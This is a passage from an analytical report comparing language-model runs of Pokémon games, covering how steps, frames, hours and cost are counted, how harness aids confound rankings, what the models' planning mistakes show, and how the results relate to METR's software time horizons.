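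Pathfinding tools also affect step counts. One call to Gemini's pathfinder could replace several calls to Claude's navigator, which stopped at the edge of the screen.

Hu's tests of Fable 5 are among the few that report both turns and button presses. The model reached its first badge 1.6 times as fast in Sapphire as in FireRed when measured in turns, but only about 1.3 times as fast when measured in button presses. For most runs in the table, nobody has published the average number of presses per step, so one unit can't be converted into the other.

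Each unit can change for reasons that have nothing to do with how well the model plays:

| Unit | What can change it |
|---|---|
| Step | How many buttons the harness accepts at once, and whether a tool walks whole routes |
| Button press | Whether the count includes presses made by a pathfinding tool |
| Frame of game time | Text speed and battle animations |
| Hour | Server speed, outages and breaks |
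| Dollar | Prices, and how much old text the harness resends |

Frames are the best of these measures for comparing play because the game sets their length. At about 60 frames a second, the frame counts to the first badge in *SpeedrunBench* equal 45 minutes of play for Claude Opus 5, 79 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 133 for Grok 4.6. These totals presumably exclude the models' thinking time, since the models ran at their highest reasoning setting and could not have made many decisions in 45 minutes.

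### Why hours tell a different story from steps

A run's duration is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Gemini's second Blue run took 2.9 times fewer steps than its first, but the average step went from about 27 seconds to 40, or 1.45 times as long, so the run was only twice as fast. GPT-5 took 2.8 times fewer steps than o3, but its average step took about 1.3 times as long, so it finished a little over twice as fast.

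The two improvements are almost the same size, whether measured in steps or hours. GPT-5 was a new model, while Gemini's second run used only a newer version of 2.5 Pro, along with a finished harness, a changed prompt and perhaps better luck. So a gain as large as GPT-5's doesn't have to come from a much better model.

The broken step counter in Gemini's first run makes little difference to the ratio. If the total still omits the first 48 hours, and Gemini played at its usual pace during them, about 6,700 steps are missing. Adding them would raise the ratio from 2.9 to 3.1.

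Step counts and times differ even more for Yellow Legacy. Gemini's run took 160,000 turns, more than four times the steps of its second Blue run. But on the one stretch with known times, a turn took about 13 seconds. At that pace, the whole run would have taken about 580 hours, only 1.4 times as long as the Blue run.

The time per step depends on how long the model reasons, how often it calls helpers, and how busy the company's servers are. On the main streams, slow reasoning adds hours but does no harm in the game, because the emulator waits for the model.

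### What the runs cost

Developers of the main streams use the models for free, so most cost figures for full runs are outsiders' estimates. One forum user's estimate for o3 comes to about 36 cents a step, or $6,500 for the whole game.

Hu paid for the Fable 5 tests and published the bills, which come to 3.7 to 5.7 cents a turn. At the lower rate, a run as long as Gemini's second Blue run would cost about $1,350. Cost per step also depends partly on the harness. Fable 5's steps were probably cheaper than o3's partly because Hu's harness keeps at most 20 steps of history, while o3 reportedly received about 60,000 tokens of input at every step.

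### Why nobody can subtract the harness

How much an aid helps depends on the model, so step totals can't be corrected by assuming that a stored map, for example, always saves the same share of steps. In the Emerald experiments by Karten and colleagues, the Refiner, which rewrote the player's instructions, helped Gemini 3 Pro but hurt the much weaker Flash-Lite.

More help doesn't always improve an agent's play. When the organisers of the PokéAgent Challenge let their agent search Pokémon wikis, it sometimes did worse, according to Karten and colleagues. It found contradictory information or applied advice for a different version of the game. The organisers left wiki access out of their standard harness.

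Hu argues in *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that results from a harness with many aids reflect both the engineer's work and the model's ability, and that measuring the model alone requires removing the aids. Of nine published projects Hu examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and it had no memory, so it stopped after 100 turns.

A test can rank models only if the harness gives enough help for some of them to make progress, but not so much that they all finish. Without any aids, nearly every model scored zero in 2025. The useful amount of help shrinks as models improve. Researchers learned very little from vision-only play of a full game in 2025, but by mid-2026 it had become a reasonable test for the strongest models.

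### Errands in a different order

Progress charts usually plot milestones against steps. This works if every model reaches the milestones in the same order, but parts of Pokémon Red have no fixed order.

For example, one model wins the Celadon gym at step 1,000 and clears the Rocket Hideout at step 5,000. Another clears the hideout at step 4,000 and wins the gym at step 5,000. Both have done the same work by step 5,000. If the chart lists the gym first, the second model's line has to go backwards. The person drawing it can avoid this in two ways:

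- Delay the hideout to step 5,000. The second model then seems to have achieved nothing for 5,000 steps.
- Move the gym forward to step 4,000. The second model then seems to have won a badge 1,000 steps before it did.

Google's chart of the two Blue runs in *Gemini 2.5* lists events in the order they happened, using the second run's order where the two conflict. This choice alone makes the second run look a bit more orderly, because only the first run's line can go backwards.

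The problem is worse for models that switch between tasks. Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do something else and finished it later. One viewer could not tell how the creator of a chart of the Claude runs had turned such data into a line that always rises. Badge counts have the same weakness. Opus 4.5's count stayed at three while it was away from the Celadon gym, working through the Rocket Hideout.

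One solution is to count finished milestones in any order, although this treats a short errand and a long dungeon as equal. Another is to compare runs only at points that require the same earlier work from everyone, such as the entrance to Victory Road, which requires all eight badges.

### Which comparisons hold up best

The best evidence from the streams comes from successive models run in nearly the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 played the same game with no known major change to the harness. Both reached Victory Road, and Opus 4.6 got there in about 200,000 fewer steps.

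Even without its long delays in Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion, Opus 4.5 took at least 37,000 steps, with about 29,000 before Silph Co. and 8,000 in the Safari Zone. Opus 4.6 needed fewer steps than that to reach Victory Road, so it was probably the better player. The size of its lead depends on whether one treats Opus 4.5's delays as bad luck or bad play. Without them, Opus 4.5 might have taken only 1.2 times as many steps as Opus 4.6.

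Zhang's race between two Gemini models in Crystal is similar evidence.

The furthest point a model reached is also fairly safe to compare. It doesn't depend on step length or server speed, and it clearly shows that Claude improved from 3.7 Sonnet, which earned three badges, to Opus 4.7, which beat the game. But it depends on how long the developer lets a run continue. It also can't distinguish between models that all finish or all stop at the same obstacle, so Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are equal by this measure.

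### Tests with fixed conditions

*Orak* has every model try to beat Brock, the first gym leader in Pokémon Red. The model receives its location, party, bag and the text on the screen, and can press buttons or call ready-made tools. The score is the percentage of 12 story events that the model triggers before it runs out of steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, or ten events, and GPT-4o scored 38.9, or fewer than five on average.

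Both models had the same tools and limits, so this comparison is better evidence of a gap between them than any two streams. But it covers only the opening of the game, and the models could play from text alone. Speed also doesn't affect the score as long as the model stays within the limit.

The speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge did more to separate the model from the harness. The task was to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, with 15 milestones along the way. Agents received the screen image and their party's species, levels and health, but the organisers withheld items, moves and the state of puzzles. They ranked entries by milestones reached, then by time, and used the number of actions only to break ties. The emulator kept running while the agent was thinking, so a slow model lost time.

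In their own tests, the organisers measured the effects of the model and the harness separately. They ran five leading models in one harness, and compared that harness with general coding tools such as Claude Code.

In the common harness, the ranking of the models depends on the measure. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone but cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models, and GPT-5.2 fell in between in both time and cost. Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took 3.2 times as long as its fastest on the same short route, which is a larger gap than the one between o3 and GPT-5, which had one run each. Luck probably evens out somewhat over a full game, but this variation is a good reason not to trust a twofold or threefold difference between single runs.

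Of the 22 teams with valid entries in the competition, six reached all 15 milestones. The winner, Heatz, used trained neural networks to play and finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds and 1,608 steps. The fifth-place team, Deepest, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and took 2 hours 4 minutes but only 649 steps, the fewest of the six, which earned it a judges' award. Heatz averaged 1.5 seconds per step, compared with 11.5 for Deepest.

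Deepest's low count is also partly due to its aids. The team gave the agent a guidebook with the rival's location and the starter to choose, along with pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise, though the agent had no access to the full map.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that every result in these tests measures the combined performance of a model and its harness. A different harness might change the ranking of the five models.

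*SpeedrunBench* also uses one harness for all models, and shows why completion alone is a poor measure once several models can finish. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge, so a test that scored only completion would rate them equal, even though Grok took three times as many frames as Opus.

In the benchmark's second test, models can't see the game. They edit a complete recording of button presses and can have it replayed up to 200 times. In Pokémon, they all started from Opus 5's recording, and none shortened it by more than 1%. Every model therefore ended at about 395% of the human record time, which mostly reflects how fast Opus 5 had played.

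The same test included Tuxemon, a similar but less famous open-source game. The rankings of ten models on the two games were almost uncorrelated (−0.18). *SpeedrunBench* concludes that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. This may be right, but the evidence is weak, because a ranking based on differences of less than 1% could easily be noise.

### Jev: when the harness lists the options

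Jev is a decision model, not a language model. It chooses from a list of options and gives the odds for each. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports the developer's claim that Jev finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it when it got stuck. Jev can only pick from a list and can't do much with advice, so the coaching presumably consisted of changes to the code that wrote the list.

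In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen says that Jev only knew where to go next because it had a guide. He has a commercial reason to stress this, since the remark introduces an advertisement for an on-screen guide sold by his employer, Frigade. The guide still matters, because Claude had to work out for itself that it should try the burgled house in Cerulean City, or that a key on the floor of Silph Co. was worth picking up. A guide and a list of options that settled such questions in advance would remove much of what held Claude up for months.

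Downing's headline contrasts Jev's week with the months that chatbots spent stalled. Jev took about as many hours as GPT-5 and was faster than Claude Opus 4.7, which needed at least two weeks, going by the dates. But Jev had help from the code, the guide and Opus 5, and it's impossible to tell from the time alone how much Jev contributed.

A simple, helpful control would be to run the same code with a program that picks options at random. If each list had four options, only one of which moved the game forward, and wrong choices just wasted time, the random program would need four tries per decision on average and would still finish. If it got permanently stuck where Jev did not, that would show that Jev's choices mattered.

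## What do the runs show about planning over long tasks?

Planning here means choosing subgoals, ordering them by what each requires, keeping to them, and revising them when they fail. The order in which a model did things is better evidence of planning than its step total, because a wasted day adds the same number of steps whether the model was pursuing the wrong goal or walking into a wall.

Victory Road is a good example because it requires Strength, and getting Strength requires the gold teeth from the Safari Zone. A player who works backwards from Victory Road will pick up the teeth on the same visit as Surf, instead of thinking only about the current errand and leaving with just Surf.

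### Why observers look to Pokémon for this

Hershey told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint carried, that Pokémon is "a lot less constrained" than Pong and other games researchers have used. A Pong player who makes a mistake loses a point within seconds, but a Pokémon player who has to choose between training the current team and catching new Pokémon may only find out in a gym hours later whether the choice was right. Neubig prefers Pokémon to tests made of separate questions for the same reason.

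Hershey says that when he works with Anthropic's customers, he often passes on practices he learned from the stream, and he gives the memory system he built for it as an example. So at least some of the lessons that carry over to office work are about harnesses rather than the models' ability to plan.

Karten and colleagues point out that even the opening of Pokémon Emerald, which looks like a straight line on a map, sends the player back to earlier areas and has some objectives that depend on others.

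A player can finish Pokémon without planning very well. The game blocks the road with obstacles such as guards and trees until the player has done the necessary errand, so getting the order wrong usually does little harm. The player also keeps badges, items and levels after almost every mistake. A win is therefore weak evidence that a model plans well, and its mistakes are more informative.

### Four mistakes

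| Model | What it did | What failed | Did it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Took Surf from the Safari Zone but left the gold teeth | Looking ahead to a later requirement | Yes, after the Pokémon Mansion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solved Victory Road again after losing to the Elite Four | Revising a route when a shorter one became available | It won, but viewers don't say whether it ever took the shorter route |
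| Claude Opus 4.7 | Left Rock Tunnel to fetch Flash | Choosing a useful subgoal | Yes, after a detour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Switched between dungeons it could have finished | Keeping to a subgoal | Yes, it returned and finished them |

Opus 4.5 left the gold teeth behind even though it knew they could be traded for Strength. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the model as obsessed with its short-term goal and uninterested in doing two things at once, even when both would serve the larger aim. That fits this case, since the model had come for Surf. But the teeth are also an item on the ground, and Opus 4.5 put little value on items, which may explain the mistake as well as poor foresight does.

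The mistake also set Opus 4.5 back only by a quick second trip, because nothing on the way to Victory Road required Strength. One viewer called the mistake a clear failure of long-term planning, but thought some earlier models would never have recovered from it.

Gemini walked through Victory Road again to reach the Elite Four, although it could have used Fly. Its old plan still worked, and it apparently didn't check whether there was now a better one. The walk may have earned its party some experience, but nobody reports that Gemini chose it for that reason. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini made nearly the opposite mistake when it spent a long time trying and failing to fly to the Power Plant.

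Opus 4.7 took a detour to fetch Flash before crossing a dark cave, though darkness wasn't what was holding it up. The detour would be good planning for a human player, but to avoid it, the model would have had to work out what was stopping it. Guides to the game commonly recommend Flash here, so the idea may have come from memory.

Switching dungeons is harder to judge, because leaving can be the right decision, as it seemed to be for Opus 4.5 at the Celadon gym.

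Whether leaving helps depends on why the model is stuck. If a model has a 10% chance of finding the way out in every 100 steps, it needs 1,000 steps on average. Leaving and coming back doesn't improve its chances, so a 400-step round trip is wasted. But if the model wrongly believes that the right path is a wall, it can't get out until it drops that belief. In that case it gives up no chance of getting out by going elsewhere, and it may have lost the belief by the time it returns. Viewers thought Opus 4.7 often left places where it only needed more time.

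Viewers reported all four mistakes, and they tend to remember odd decisions. Nobody has counted how often the models did tasks in a sensible order, but Opus 4.5 must have done so many times to reach Victory Road with eight badges. The mistakes wasted much less time than getting stuck did. Opus 4.5 lost most of its time in Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion, where it had identified what to look for but couldn't find it.

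### Did the models get better at planning?

Viewers of the Claude stream think newer models plan ahead better. One had criticised Opus 4.5 for neglecting trivial actions that would have helped a little later, and thought Opus 4.7 was better at this. For example, Opus 4.7 bought revives after narrowly losing to the Champion.

The race in Pokémon Crystal is better evidence, since both Gemini models had the same harness. Quantum Zeitgeist credits the winner, Gemini 3 Pro, with a complex strategy for the last battle. However, it gained much of its lead in the lighthouse, where it gave up a wrong assumption about the pits. So the race shows that the newer model was better at revising a plan, but it is weaker evidence about foresight, which Opus 4.5 lacked in the Safari Zone.

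There are several other explanations for the models' progress.

Persistence kept Opus 4.5's run going, but the model also needed some other ability to get as far as it did. Some viewers credit its progress mainly to its refusal to give up, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was persistent too. By the spring of 2025, Sonnet had taken over 200,000 actions in its public run and had three badges. Opus 4.5 had eight after about 230,000 steps. The harness had changed between the two runs, though probably not enough to account for the five extra badges.

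Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that the first challenge for a language model playing a game is to understand what it sees: "What do these pixels mean?" Trouble with this step is a good explanation for many of the long delays, and for the near-zero scores that models got from raw screenshots in 2025. When a model can't find a door, its run doesn't show whether it would have chosen the right building.

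Poor vision doesn't explain the mistakes in the table nearly as well. Gemini could read its location and its map as text when it walked back through Victory Road, and Opus 4.7 could see the path through Rock Tunnel. Better vision would have saved the models a lot of time, but it wouldn't have fixed these decisions.

Researchers disagree about how much models' memory of game guides matters. Karten and colleagues accept that models have read a lot about Pokémon, but argue that turning this knowledge into thousands of good decisions is very different from recalling an answer. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tests based on Game Boy games, calls the existing benchmarks heavily contaminated.

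Both have a point, but *GameBoyWorlds* has the stronger case on planning, because the order of the errands is what models remember best from written guides. When a model does things in the right order in Kanto, it's hard to tell whether it worked the order out or remembered it.

The tests in *GameBoyWorlds* support this. An agent playing Pokémon Crystal got its first Pokémon quickly. In Pokémon Brown, a ROM hack, the agent made no meaningful progress, although it only had to walk south to the next town and meet the professor there to get its first Pokémon. Forgetting can also undo a plan that starts well. In one run, the agent forgot that it already had a first Pokémon and kept trying to choose another.

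Some harnesses do part of the planning. *Research Notes* says a harness masks a model's lack of long-term context and "executive function". GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*. That paper calls GPT-5.1's harness fairly minimal but credits a minimap and good prompts. The prompts made the model explore nearly everything before doing anything else. This policy was sensible, and Opus 4.5 badly needed it in Silph Co., but it came from the developer rather than the model.

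The models probably knew much of the order of the main tasks from training and lost most of their time to poor vision and poor searching. The clearest improvement in planning is that newer models abandon a failing approach sooner. Runs of famous games can't show how well a model would order the tasks in a game it had never read about.

### Five hours of software and weeks in one building

Opus 4.5 did far better on long software tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 320 minutes (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026). The 95% interval for this 50% time horizon is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes.

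The figure is also somewhat out of date. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Even with the full reduction, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes, or more than four hours.

Opus 4.5 spent roughly 300 hours in Silph Co., judging by its average pace. That figure isn't comparable to the model's time horizon of about five hours on code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the METR tasks they complete.

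The right comparison is with the time a person needs for Silph Co. There is no good measurement of this, but a whole playthrough takes about 25 hours, so one or two hours is a reasonable guess. METR's curve predicts a model's chance of success as

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. For β, we also need the horizon at another success rate. An earlier version of METR's estimate gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers make β about 0.58. The curve then gives:

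| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 25 hours | 28% |

Opus 4.5 took at least 150 times as long as a person to get through Silph Co. If Silph Co. were like METR's software tasks, the model would have had a better than even chance of getting through, probably in less time than a person. The last row is the least reliable because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

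Pokémon Red may also not be one 25-hour task. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Pokémon is only partly divisible, because the errands have to be done in a certain order, but a new player could take over a saved game at most points with a few lines of notes. The Pokémon Mansion is closer to METR's example of a real long task, which is debugging a complex system where each new problem makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

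### Why software is easier for these models

Language models handle text best, and code is text. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Dividing the 320-minute horizon by these factors gives about three to eight minutes. With a five-minute horizon and the same β, the predicted chance of success at a one-hour building falls from 71% to about 19%. The estimate used models available by March 2025, and nobody has fitted such a curve to Pokémon, but the lower prediction makes the weeks spent in Silph Co. much less surprising.

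The difficulty of working from pixels may only partly explain the short horizons in the two computer-use tests. In one test, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined. But the other gave models the structure of a web page as text, and their horizons were still about 50 times shorter than in other fields. METR doesn't know why. Models may struggle to navigate an unfamiliar place, whether a website or an office tower, even when they can read everything.

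Mistakes can be harder to notice in Pokémon than in programming. A program that fails usually produces an error message, often with a line number. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In Pokémon, Opus 4.5 could walk past the Card Key for weeks without any sign that it had missed something.

Programmers also correct the model. In a comment on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, one programmer said that Opus 4.5 could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, working from extensive notes it wrote itself, which the programmer read and made small corrections to. On the stream, nobody told Claude that the odd-looking rug was the lift. This difference can't explain the METR result, where the model works without such help, but it may explain why people who use Claude for programming find the stream so surprising.

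Thomas Kwa of METR points out in a note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026) that developers can train a model on any task a computer can grade, and do so extensively. Opus 4.5 has therefore probably practised tasks like METR's a lot, but there is no evidence that it practised Pokémon. A computer can grade Pokémon too, for example by giving a point for each milestone, as Karten and colleagues do. The gap between results on METR's tasks and on Pokémon may therefore reflect what companies have chosen to train as much as what these models could learn.

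METR stops an agent that runs out of tokens or time and scores the attempt as a failure. The stream had no such limit until the next model came out. Opus 4.5 eventually got through Silph Co. on the stream, but it would almost certainly have failed under METR's rules, so its Pokémon result makes it look better than METR's method would.

### What the gap does and does not imply

METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Kwa mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. So the weeks in Silph Co. don't show that METR's estimate is wrong, or that Opus 4.5 is useless for several hours of programming.

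However, the gap is a good reason not to treat the software figure as a measure of planning in general. A model may plan well in a code base partly because it can read every file and test every change. If the same model has to explore a building to find out what is in it and remember where it has looked, its ability to plan may make little difference. Someone who wants to use an agent for work that resembles neither code nor a Game Boy game should test it on that work.

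The two results are only loosely connected, as the next model shows. METR's March post gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice the figure for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when only METR's private tasks are counted. Opus 4.6 played Pokémon faster but got no further than the same cave. Opus 4.7 got through the cave, but it had no published time horizon when METR updated its list in May 2026.

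Researchers could measure a time horizon for Pokémon directly. They would save the game at the entrance to each building and time people who have never played it. They would then give a model six attempts at each building, the number METR uses, with a limit of perhaps 5,000 steps per attempt. At about five cents a step, roughly what Hu paid for Fable 5, the six attempts would cost at most $1,500 per building. Testing the model on the same buildings once with screenshots and once with an accurate text map would show how much of the gap comes from vision.
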